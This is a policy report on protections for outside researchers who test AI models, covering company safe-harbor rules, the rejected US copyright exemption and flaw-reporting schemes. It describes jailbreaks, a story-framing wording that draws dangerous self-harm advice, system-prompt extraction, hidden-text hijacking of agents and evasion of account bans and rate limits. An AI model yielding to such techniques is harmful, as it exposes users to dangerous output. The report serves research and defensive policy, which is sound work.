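Longpre and colleagues compared the rules for seven companies' main AI systems. Every company's usage policy restricted what people could ask its system to do. The table shows what each company offered, as of early 2024, to researchers who broke those restrictions for a test.

| Company | Legal promise to testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons when it acts | Offers an appeal |
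|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covers security research and, since January 2024, some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None listed | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Covers security research only, and the company judges good faith | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Covers security and privacy flaws only, and the company judges good faith | No | No | No |
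| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but it allows stress testing if the tester reports harmful outputs | No | No | No |

The entry for Google is doubtful, because the researchers list no safe harbor for it in their comparison but count it in their text among the companies that protect security research. Either way, a promise about security research covers problems such as unauthorized access to an account, but not a researcher who gets a chatbot to produce hate speech or drop its refusals.

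Meta differed from the others because anyone could download its Llama 2 model and test it on their own computer, with no account to lose. Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers did most of this kind of work on Llama models and on OpenAI's. Researchers chose OpenAI's models because so many people used them. Many were nervous about testing them, but OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

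### Midjourney's suspensions and OpenAI's accusation of hacking

Midjourney suspended accounts most often of the four companies known to have done so during public-interest research. Reid Southen, a film artist who co-wrote the paper, tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted movie characters. In January 2024 he and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, reported that the generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. The company gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

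Midjourney's terms of service at the time also threatened users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money as a result: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues took this as an attempt to deter research like Southen's. The clause applied to every user, but anyone who repeats his test has to ask for protected characters on purpose, so they would find it hard to deny acting knowingly.

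OpenAI made the accusation in a copyright lawsuit that the New York Times had filed against it in December 2023. When OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the suit, it described the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT as hacking. The newspaper's lead counsel replied that it was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" of copying, according to Sharon Goldman's VentureBeat article *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*.

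Longpre and colleagues cite the episode to show that the legal risk to researchers is real. It is weaker evidence than the suspensions, because OpenAI made the accusation to defend itself against a lawsuit, and the newspaper was looking for proof of infringement rather than testing a product to help correct its flaws. But a graduate student who reads that OpenAI regards unwelcome prompts as hacking has reason to worry about a claim under the CFAA.

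### What researchers told one another

The rest of the paper's evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and colleagues who test AI systems. Many of these researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting. Some had an incentive to choose less offensive subjects, such as text instead of images, even if the risks there were smaller. Others shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. Participants had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join the company's access program, while people without connections might never hear back.

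In his FAR.AI talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) described another fear, that researchers who broke a company's rules would spoil their chances of a job there. He also pointed out that tricks that work on one company's model often work on others, and the person who discovers one may not know whom to tell. He said Google pays more than $12 million a year for reports of security flaws, whereas testers who find other problems with AI may have to search for an individual employee's email address to report them.

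"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" calls this sample skewed because it leaves out people who never started such research or gave it up for fear of legal trouble. For that reason, the sample probably understates the deterrent effect. But the people in these discussions were about to ask companies for protection, and the paper doesn't count how many of them reported each problem. Their accounts are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are.

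### The legal commitment

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording that companies could adopt. The company would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. Four clauses make the promise more specific:

- The company will not bring a claim under the DMCA against researchers for getting round technical protections on the services that the policy covers.
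- It will treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. A company that has given its consent has no basis for a claim. The question that the Supreme Court left open in Van Buren, whether a contract can make access unauthorized, would no longer matter between the company and the researcher.
- It will waive any terms of service that forbid the testing, but only for research under the policy. A researcher who uses the same account to write spam still breaks the contract.
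- If somebody else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" takes its definition of good faith from the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy and extends it from security flaws to any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids. A test for bias would therefore qualify.

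"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" says it is most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. A company with that power can decide after an embarrassing publication that the researcher never acted in good faith, so she can't rely on the promise when she plans her work. Under the proposal she could defend her conduct in court, which is a real improvement, though a small organization like AlgorithmWatch might still be unable to afford a case it could win.

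### The technical commitment and the researcher's duties

Longpre and colleagues noted when they introduced the letter that a company can promise not to sue a researcher and still close her account or limit how many requests she sends. Under their technical commitment, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. This is milder than the promise not to sue, which is understandable because a company can decide not to sue but can hardly guarantee that an automated filter will never flag a researcher's prompts.

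The company would also agree not to use possible harm to its interests as a reason to limit research. It would run an access program in which independent reviewers consider proposals openly and without long delays. If it restricted an account for alleged misuse, it would offer a transparent appeal, and it would reinstate researchers it had penalized for good-faith work.

In return, the researcher would accept duties that security researchers already know:

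- She tests only the systems that the policy covers.
- She reports flaws promptly. She keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law.
- She doesn't disrupt the service, destroy data or make it worse for other users.
- She doesn't deliberately look at other people's data. If a flaw exposes some, she stops testing, reports it immediately and deletes her copies.

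### A self-harm test under the scheme

Suppose a university researcher wants to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers to people considering self-harm. She writes 50 situations in 8 wordings each and sends every prompt 5 times, collecting 2,000 answers.

Longpre and colleagues sketched a registration form for such projects. A researcher would enter her name, university and account ID, the purpose and dates of the study, and the forbidden subjects it will touch on, such as self-harm. If the company's filter then flags her account during testing, an employee would use the form to check whether she belongs to a recognized research institution, whether her prompts fit the subject and dates she gave, and whether she has followed the disclosure rules, which she could break by publishing early, for example. If she passes these checks, her account would stay open.

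If the company still had concerns, it could suspend her and give its reasons to her department. She could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and the suggested time for a decision is about 30 days. Her work on that model would stop in the meantime. If the company updated the chatbot during those weeks, the second half of her answers would come from a different system than the first.

Suppose 60 of the 2,000 answers contain dangerous advice, a failure rate of 3%. Of those, 45 come from a single wording, in which the user claims to be writing a story. She sent 250 prompts with that wording, so their failure rate is 18%. She reports this to the company, waits 90 days while its staff work on the problem, and then publishes the failures along with the 1,940 harmless answers. Because she followed the rules, the company's promise not to sue her covers all 2,000 prompts.

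The promise would not cover her testing of another company's product. If she tried her prompts on a counseling app built on the same model, she would also need permission from the app's owner.

### Approval before testing or review after a suspension

Longpre and colleagues proposed two ways to tell researchers from people who falsely claim to be researchers. In a pre-review, a university, public body or nonprofit approves the researcher before she starts, and the company does not suspend her account. In a post-review, the company suspends accounts as usual, but a researcher can appeal under published criteria, ideally to an independent body.

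Pre-review gives the researcher more certainty and reduces the company's workload. The University of Michigan had already acted as a trusted intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. For AI models, Longpre and colleagues wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing and other resources with researchers, to help choose the partner organizations. The partners would be responsible for any misuse by the people they approved, so a cautious university might turn down the projects that companies most dislike. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also weaken the arrangement by accepting only a few friendly partners.

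Post-review requires less trust from companies because they keep control of their accounts. It also lets in people no institution would have approved. But a researcher has to lose her account before anyone hears her case. If companies publish their decisions and reasons, outsiders can at least notice when a company keeps suspending its critics.

The registration scheme in the self-harm example combines the two, but it could exclude independent researchers. The legal commitment, like the Knight Institute's proposal, protects anyone who behaves properly, whereas under the registration scheme the company also asks whether the account holder belongs to a recognized academic or research institution. Southen, whose suspensions are the paper's best-documented case, was working as an independent artist and might well have failed that test.

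### Liability that neither promise removes

A company can give up its own right to sue, but it cannot stop prosecutors from bringing charges. Its consent would probably help a researcher accused of unauthorized access, because that offense depends on the lack of permission. It would not help her if the content she generates is itself illegal. In some places, a tester who knowingly gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children commits a crime, even if she is trying to show that the safeguards fail.

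Longpre and colleagues asked governments to write clear guidelines for such cases and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors. A legislature could pass a safe harbor into law, or a justice department could announce whom it won't prosecute, as the US Department of Justice had done for security research. Longpre and colleagues wrote their clauses for American law and left other countries to later work. The proposal covers only released systems.

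Third parties can sue researchers too. A film studio, for example, might claim that a researcher infringed its copyright by getting a model to draw its characters. The first version of the paper proposed "indemnifying" public-interest research, and the letter uses the same verb. A company that indemnified the researcher would normally cover her losses from the studio's suit, often including her legal costs and perhaps the damages. Under the drafted clauses, the company would only help make it known that she acted in good faith.

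*Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the version for a machine-learning conference that July, uses "protecting" instead. That word fits the clauses better and describes a promise that companies could more easily accept, since few would agree to pay the legal bills of researchers whose work they did not commission.

### Would the scheme help malicious users?

In his FAR.AI talk, Longpre said the commitments "do not protect malicious use". According to the paper, protection depends on what a person did, which is judged afterward. A fraudster who claims to be a researcher will have broken the disclosure rules or the law, so he loses the protection and the company can act against him as before.

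This is convincing for the legal promise, because the prospect of a contract lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone who wants a chatbot's help with fraud, and he gains nothing from a promise he can't invoke.

The technical promise is different because closing an account stops misuse while it is happening. If an exemption keeps the account open, a malicious user gets answers before anyone examines his conduct, and he keeps them after losing the exemption. Under the registration scheme, he would first need a place at a recognized institution or a stolen account code. Few people would go to that trouble for insults or spam they can get from a downloaded model. Some might do so for help with a weapon, and a single mistaken approval in such a case could do great harm. The paper leaves special rules for the most dangerous material to each company's disclosure policy.

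If a company hasn't fixed a flaw when the 90 days run out, others may learn from the researcher's published report how to exploit it. Security researchers accept this risk because a deadline pressures companies to act, and because criminals may find the flaw anyway.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" argues that the benefits of protecting researchers outweigh the risk of misuse, but it acknowledges that others may disagree and calls for more empirical work. The claim is sound for protection from lawsuits, but for protection from account suspensions it depends on how well the reviewers screen applicants and how dangerous the model's answers could be.

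### The companies' first responses

In late January 2024, before the letter came out but after seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues judged this the closest that any of the seven companies came to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope unclear. The word "academic", for example, could exclude artists and journalists. Longpre's team emailed OpenAI to ask what research its usage policy exempted but got no reply.

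OpenAI and Google had no immediate comment when Mearian asked them about the letter. At the White House in July 2023, the leading AI companies had promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In the June 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, supporters of a safe harbor wrote that few of those companies had kept that promise. Stanford HAI's February 2025 policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

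## The rejected request for a US copyright exemption for AI research

A company can promise not to sue researchers under Section 1201 of the DMCA, but only the federal government can exempt them from it. In March 2024, two weeks after the open letter was published, several people who wrote the paper behind it backed a request for an exemption. The government rejected the request in October, although the officials who advised against it considered the research valuable. They concluded that Section 1201 probably doesn't forbid the research, and that the real obstacles were the companies' terms of service and their control over accounts.

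### What Section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Film studios encrypt DVDs, for example, and a person who breaks the encryption can be liable even if she only wants a short clip for a purpose that copyright law allows.

Under the statute, a measure controls access if a user ordinarily has to supply information, or apply some process, with the copyright owner's authority before she can get at the work. A password is the standard example. She circumvents the measure if she decrypts the work or otherwise avoids, bypasses, removes, deactivates or impairs it without the owner's authority.

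A chatbot runs on software that is probably at least partly copyrighted, such as the programs that display the chat window and filter prompts. The company that runs the chatbot requires users to have an account, limits how fast they can send prompts, and uses safeguards to block some requests. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban, or finds a wording that gets past the safeguards, has arguably bypassed a technological measure.

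Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban. The Librarian acts on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and must consult NTIA. Applicants must show that the works are copyrighted, that their use of them wouldn't be infringing, and that the ban hinders this use or probably will within three years.

Security researchers already have a copyright exemption. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy takes its definition of good-faith security research from that exemption, so tests for bias fit both poorly. The exemption also requires the tester to work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. A chatbot runs on the company's computers, so an uninvited tester meets neither condition.

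### From bias to trustworthiness

In *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He also wanted researchers to be free to share their techniques. To prevent misuse, he proposed requiring researchers to protect personal data, work with developers on the problems they found, and show that their main aim was to find and address bias.

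Weiss didn't testify at the hearing, and other supporters developed his short petition into a detailed proposal. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and OpenPolicy, a technology-policy company, argued that the exemption should cover other harmful outputs too. The council first called this work "alignment" research. Academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford preferred "trustworthiness", which they considered broader and more common, and the council adopted their word. The council's final draft would have protected good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs in an AI system", and otherwise followed the security exemption closely.

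The academics and the Hacking Policy Council named three kinds of lock that researchers have to get past: account requirements, limits on the rate of prompts, and safeguards against harmful answers. They argued that fear of liability under Section 1201 discouraged people from doing the research. In a joint letter, they cited the open letter's many signatories as proof of "broad marketplace concern" (Hacking Policy Council, 2024). The signatures show that many researchers were worried, but not how much of the worry came from Section 1201, because the open letter was about lost accounts and legal risk of every kind.

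The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote in strong support of the request's aim but left the method open. It said that independent red teaming would probably be essential to the safety of AI systems, and compared research into bias with the security research that protects computer networks. It asked the Copyright Office to make clear that the existing exemption covers security research on AI, and to consider how to protect research into bias and other harmful outputs. Senator Mark Warner also sent a letter of support.

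### The opponents

The request's opponents were mostly copyright owners and organizations that license copy protection. They included the Joint Creators, a group representing the film, music, video-game and news industries, and DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. ACT, an association of app makers, also opposed the request. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's full recommendation, sets out their arguments.

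Opponents said the exemption was far too broad. Manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, so DVD CCA and AACS LA feared that a right to get around locks on AI systems would also let people get around locks on films. A lawyer for the Joint Creators said the draft covered "any computer under the sun".

The opponents also said that the supporters had not identified a digital lock that researchers needed to break. Nobody was proposing to crack a password, they argued, and talking a chatbot out of a refusal gives a person no more access to the underlying software than before. They said that the contracts researchers had accepted kept them out, and that the Copyright Office has no power over contracts. Finally, they thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology, and wanted lawmakers and regulators to decide.

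The fear about disc players concerned the exemption's wording, so a narrower draft could easily address it. The argument about contracts was much more damaging because it would be a reason to reject even a perfectly drafted exemption.

### The Register's reasons

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies run on their own computers and offer online. This excluded the disc players. It also excluded downloadable models, because the supporters hadn't shown that Section 1201 hindered research on them. As evidence, she cited Longpre and colleagues' own account of why researchers favored Meta's models.

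She then accepted much of the supporters' case. Some of the software was probably copyrighted, though it was unclear which parts a chatbot user gets access to. If the research involved copying that would otherwise infringe copyright, it would count as fair use, since it produces information about a system's faults and doesn't replace the system in the market.

The request failed because Perlmutter found that AI companies could still stop researchers from doing their work if Section 1201 didn't exist. A company can close an account, change a model in the middle of a study or withhold information about which model it is running. She quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had made the same point about legal safe harbors.

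She also doubted that any of the three supposed locks was a lock in the statute's sense, or that researchers were circumventing it:

- Accounts: a login does control access, and hacking into one could violate Section 1201. But a banned researcher who opens a new account enters with a valid password. Most district courts to consider the question have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even without authorization.
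- Rate limits: these don't ask the user for anything before letting her in. They require her to stop sending prompts for a while. One of the supposed methods of circumvention was a program that waits longer after each error message, which is closer to obeying the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. Switching between internet addresses probably didn't count either.
- Safeguards: a user needs no code or permission to get an answer, because countless ordinary prompts pass the filters. A jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round the safeguards, goes through the same system as any other prompt and doesn't disable anything. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but it can do so by accident, so that training is unlikely to qualify as an effective lock.

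Perlmutter therefore attributed the researchers' difficulties to the terms of service and the companies' control of their own systems, not to Section 1201.

The evidence of harm didn't persuade Perlmutter. *MasterKey* left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. This showed that suspensions hinder research, but the researchers never said they would have evaded the suspensions if that had been legal. After Midjourney banned Reid Southen, he opened two more accounts and finished his project, and Perlmutter found no sign that the company had threatened him under Section 1201. She was also unconvinced by Longpre and colleagues' estimate of what suspensions cost testers, because they gave no source for it and didn't compare the sum with a normal research budget.

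She doubted that a claim under Section 1201 could succeed, so she wanted at least one concrete case of research that someone had abandoned because of that section, and the supporters had none. She did not require proof that a company had threatened anyone, but the standard is still hard to meet, since people who give up a project rarely publish their reasons. It is fair for a rule that lifts a specific prohibition, though, because permission to break digital locks doesn't help researchers who are afraid of being sued for breach of contract.

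Perlmutter also warned that if the government exempted good-faith research from Section 1201, a court might infer that anyone else who sends the same prompts violates it.

The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzanne Wilson, the office's general counsel, said afterward that the denial was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", as reported in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

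### Where NTIA disagreed

NTIA (2024) had recommended granting the exemption. Its draft omitted the requirement that testers have a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, because most of the researchers had neither. A researcher who has the company's permission hardly needs an exemption, and Perlmutter made the same point about the council's draft.

NTIA agreed with her that new accounts and rate limits fall outside Section 1201. It drew on the CFAA cases, including Sandvig v. Barr, in which courts had refused to treat breaches of website terms as crimes. NTIA warned that if opening a new account after a suspension were circumvention, anyone who did so on any online service could be liable.

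NTIA and Perlmutter disagreed about jailbreaks. Many chatbots work under a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from the company, which may be copyrighted. NTIA thought that if the company trains the model to keep those instructions secret, a researcher who words a request so that the model reveals them has circumvented an access control. This example is stronger than most of the supporters' own, because the safeguard restricts access to a particular text. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreaking, as the supporters had described it, was unlikely to qualify as circumvention. Still, the example covers a small part of the research. Someone who tests how a chatbot answers people in distress, for instance, may have no interest in its instructions.

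NTIA also rejected the argument that contracts were the whole problem. The penalty for breaking a contract may be much lower than the liability under Section 1201, so a researcher might be willing to break a contract but still be deterred by Section 1201. In 2021 the Register had accepted similar reasoning about security research. But the reasoning depends on whether researchers have good grounds to fear Section 1201, and Perlmutter thought that here they mostly didn't.

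As a fallback, NTIA asked the Register of Copyrights to read the security exemption as covering at least some research into bias and harmful outputs, arguing that a biased answer can be a "security flaw". She declined, saying that nobody had applied to expand that exemption and that it would rarely help anyway, because it requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission.

She added that she would have "significant reservations" about any exemption for testing on other people's servers. Running a large AI model costs money, and heavy use by uninvited testers could make it harder for companies to offer cheap or free services. The record does not show how large those costs would be, but future applicants will have to address this concern.

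### What an exemption could have changed

The Hacking Policy Council and the academics had asked the office to say so clearly if it decided that these measures weren't locks under the statute, and it largely did. A researcher whose university lawyers worry about Section 1201 can now show them the Register's view that creating new accounts, getting around rate limits and using jailbreak prompts probably don't violate it. But the Register limited her findings to the evidence before her, and a court could disagree. An exemption would have given firmer protection to anyone who met its conditions.

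That protection would still have been narrow. NTIA's draft stated that researchers who qualified could be liable under other laws, including the CFAA. The company could also sue the self-harm researcher for breaking its terms of service, and close her account. Weiss wanted researchers to be able to share their tools, but an exemption might not have allowed this, because a separate part of Section 1201 restricts the supply of circumvention tools. NTIA acknowledged that the Copyright Office may lack the authority to resolve the problems that restriction causes.

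The Librarian called Section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies". NTIA agreed and added that the exemption process, held every three years, had nearly reached its limits. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act.

In a June 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, supporters of the open letter had already asked Congress to add a safe harbor for generative AI research to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill then pending that would give researchers access to social media companies' data. They also wanted the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had run a bias bounty that year, to run bounties for AI safety.

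A statute could protect researchers from contract claims as well as liability under the CFAA and Section 1201, which the Copyright Office can't do. It could also forbid companies to close accounts over good-faith testing, though lawmakers would then have to deal with malicious users who pose as researchers. The bounties would be easier to set up, but they would protect only people who test the systems they cover.

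The Copyright Office remains open to another application. The current exemptions run until October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17*, and Perlmutter encouraged researchers to take part in the next round if they can show that Section 1201 itself hinders them. The most direct evidence would be a project that someone dropped after a company threatened a Section 1201 claim. The case could also be stronger if a company required a special access code before its model would answer certain questions, because getting around the code would be much closer to breaking a lock than rewording a prompt is.

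## Flaw reporting and company safe harbor policies since the letter

After the Copyright Office rejected researchers' request in October 2024, they still needed permission from the companies whose models they tested, and they had no agreed way to report flaws to those companies. Shayne Longpre, the lead author of the paper behind the open letter, addressed both problems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, published a safe harbor text for its customers to adopt.

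### The 2025 proposal

More than 30 researchers backed the proposal, including some who had found a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, which reproduces part of a WIRED article. Longpre told WIRED that reporting was "a little bit of the Wild West" and that some people posted on social media their methods for breaking a model's safeguards.

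The proposal covers other flaws as well as security vulnerabilities. Stanford HAI cites invented answers and racial bias in medical imaging as examples, and notes that many flaws are discovered only once millions of people are using a model. The researchers therefore want companies to accept reports from outsiders as well as from their own staff and approved contractors.

MIT News summarizes three measures they recommended. Testers would write flaw reports in a standard form that comes with guidelines on good faith, large AI companies would provide the infrastructure for outsiders to submit them, and a shared system would pass the reports between providers.

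A standard form matters especially for AI because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time, and the company may have updated it since the test. A useful report must include the model version, the exact prompts, the number of attempts and the number of failures. Otherwise, an employee may try the prompt once, get a harmless answer and close the report.

### One report for three companies

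Suppose the researcher from the self-harm study takes her worst wording, in which the user claims to be writing a story, and tries it on chatbots from three companies. She sends each 250 prompts. The first chatbot gives dangerous advice 45 times (18%), the second 30 times (12%) and the third 10 times (4%).

Without a shared reporting system, a researcher who finds the same flaw in three companies' models has to write to each company. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for instance, asks people who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each one. The researcher can manage three reports, but she doesn't know which other firms have built products on the same models.

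With a shared system, she fills in one form and tags it with the names of the three models and the type of harm. A coordination center then sends the report to everyone who subscribes to those tags. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the examples of Meta subscribing to "Llama 3.3" and government agencies subscribing to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". Her report would reach the three developers, as well as the owner of a counseling app built on the first company's model if he had subscribed to that model's tag.

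Timing disclosure is harder, because companies may fix the same flaw at different speeds. Suppose the first company changes its model after two weeks and the second after two months, while the third has done nothing by day 90. If the first company explains its fix on day 14, anybody can try the wording on the other two chatbots. The center would have to get all three to agree on a date, and somebody would have to decide what to do if the third company still had no fix by then. The researcher could publish the failure rates but withhold the wording, which would put pressure on that company without showing readers how to get the advice.

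Security researchers have dealt with this problem for years. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points to guidance from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, and to Vultron, a protocol that formally models the states a case passes through when several vendors are involved. The paper also cites research which found that disclosure by outsiders made companies release patches much faster. That research covered ordinary software, so it gives less reason to expect quick fixes for a bias that a model learned from its training data.

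A center that collects working jailbreaks could also leak them. It could reduce that risk by sending the full prompts only to companies able to fix the flaw, and a summary to everyone else.

The researcher also takes a risk, because she is telling three companies that she tested their products, perhaps in breach of their terms. If only the first has promised not to sue her or close her account, the other two could use her report as evidence against her. A reporting system that reaches every company therefore works best if they all offer a safe harbor.

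Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the release of FLARE-AI, a version of the system, on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Anyone can use this open-source tool to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. It is meant to send a single report to everyone who needs it, but at launch it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to take them.

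### HackerOne's template

HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. The company had supported the request for a copyright exemption in 2024, and it lists the 2025 flaw proposal among the recommendations that its text reflects. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the text makes three promises to people who do good-faith AI research:

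- It will exempt the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policy that would get in the way.
- It will not "bring legal action against you or report you" for the research, even if the tester bypassed technological measures that protect the system.
- If somebody else takes legal action against the tester, the company will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and the company has the information.

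The promises closely follow the clauses that Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024. The second promise also addresses Section 1201 of the DMCA, because a company that agrees not to sue testers for bypassing its protective measures gives them much of what the exemption would have given everyone.

HackerOne defines good-faith AI research as work on a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This is broader than the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, which protects only tests for security flaws. HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne's definition also omits the word "solely", which the department's policy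 includes, so a tester who wants to publish a paper as well as correct a flaw has less to worry about.

The self-harm study fits this definition easily. Testing a hiring tool for bias fits less well, because the tester must use her results primarily to promote the security or safety of the AI system or of "those who use" it. To exclude such a test, a company could argue that unfair rejection isn't a matter of safety and that the tool's users are employers, not the applicants it may harm. Adding the words "or are affected by" would remove most of the difficulty.

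### Gaps in the template

A company that adopts the safe harbor text authorizes research only on AI systems it owns or controls, and states that it is "not able to authorize AI research on third-party AI systems". If the owner of the counseling app adopted the text, he could permit tests of his own software but not of the model he rents.

It is less clear whether the promises cover all of a company's systems. The statement first refers to any AI system that the company owns or controls, but the promise not to sue refers to bypassing measures that protect "the AI system in scope". HackerOne tells its customers that adopting a safe harbor doesn't change which products their programs cover. A company might therefore display the safe harbor badge on its program page but leave its main chatbot out of the program. A researcher who tested the chatbot anyway could rely on the broader wording, but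 a cautious university lawyer would tell her to ask the company first.

The promises also apply only to research "reported to us while this program is active". Researchers who publish without telling the company get no protection, and those who finish testing the week before the program closes may not get any either.

The largest gap in HackerOne's statement is that it does not prevent a company from suspending a tester's account. It also does not provide for an appeal or an independent reviewer. The statement offers a legal safe harbor but not a technical one, although account suspensions were the best-documented harm in the 2024 paper.

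The template does better on who judges good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves in 2024, but companies that adopt the template do not, so a researcher could ask a court to apply the definition. HackerOne goes further in its guidance on security research, advising companies not to decide alone or withdraw protection afterward, but it left both points out of the AI statement.

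HackerOne offers its customers the template for use in the bounty and disclosure programs it sells. It gains business if companies see a safe harbor badge as a normal part of testing AI, and it tells them that researchers may favor programs that have one. This commercial interest doesn't weaken the promises, which researchers can read for themselves. But HackerOne could have pushed harder for adoption. It turns on its security safe harbor by default in every new program, while customers have to select the one for AI.

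### Who has adopted it

No frontier model developer appears to have announced adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbor text. HackerOne's launch announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but lists no adopters.

In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bug bounty, dated May 7, 2026, the field for the AI safe harbor is blank. This is weak evidence that Anthropic has not adopted it, because the field for HackerOne's security safe harbor is also blank, though Anthropic (2026) had that protection in the older disclosure program that it closed to new reports the same day. The bounty's rules are better evidence, because they give Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, which is hard to reconcile with the template.

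### Three companies' rules in 2025 and 2026

The table applies the open letter's tests to rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the developer of Grok) have published for people who report flaws.

| | OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty announcement, March 25, 2026 | Anthropic: disclosure policy, February 14, 2025, and bug bounty rules, May 7, 2026 | xAI: reporting rules with an expiry date of June 7, 2026 |
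|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond security flaws? | Accepts some reports of safety problems and abuse, but makes no legal promise | No, the legal promise covers security research only | Takes reports of safety problems by email, but makes no legal promise |
| Who judges good faith? | Not stated | Anthropic alone | Not stated |
| Are testers' accounts protected? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Is there an appeal? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

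In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that none of seven developers offered comprehensive protection. None of the rules in this table guarantees testers a protected account or an appeal.

OpenAI (2026) has widened the range of problems it pays outsiders to report. These include attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear, separate fix. The story wording might lead directly to user harm, but it might not qualify if the only remedy is to retrain the model.

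OpenAI also pays people who show how users can evade account suspensions. The announcement offers no way for testers to regain access if OpenAI bans them, and it doesn't mention the safe harbor that OpenAI extended to some model safety research in January 2024.

Anthropic excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its disclosure policy, and so from its safe harbor, the promise not to sue. Yet in the same document it welcomes reports of jailbreaks and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. Anyone who sends such a report gives the company proof of testing that the safe harbor doesn't cover. Anthropic would have little reason to sue over a report it had asked for, but the researcher has no written promise to show her university.

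Anthropic also asks security researchers to keep a flaw confidential until they hear from the company in writing, but sets no deadline for its own reply, such as the usual 90 days. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. If it changes its policy, the old version still applies to flaws they have already disclosed, which is quite favorable to researchers.

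Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty must open their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to every request, so Anthropic can tell much of their traffic from that of ordinary users. It could use the same labels to keep its automatic filters from suspending people who test for bias or dangerous advice. A malicious user could sign up with HackerOne too, so Anthropic would still have to check who was behind an account before exempting tests on dangerous subjects.

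xAI tells participants in its bounty program that they take part "at your own risk". If xAI breaks the program's terms, it limits what it would owe them to $200 in direct damages. It pays between $250 and $20,000 for security flaws, depending on their severity.

### Jailbreak bounties by invitation

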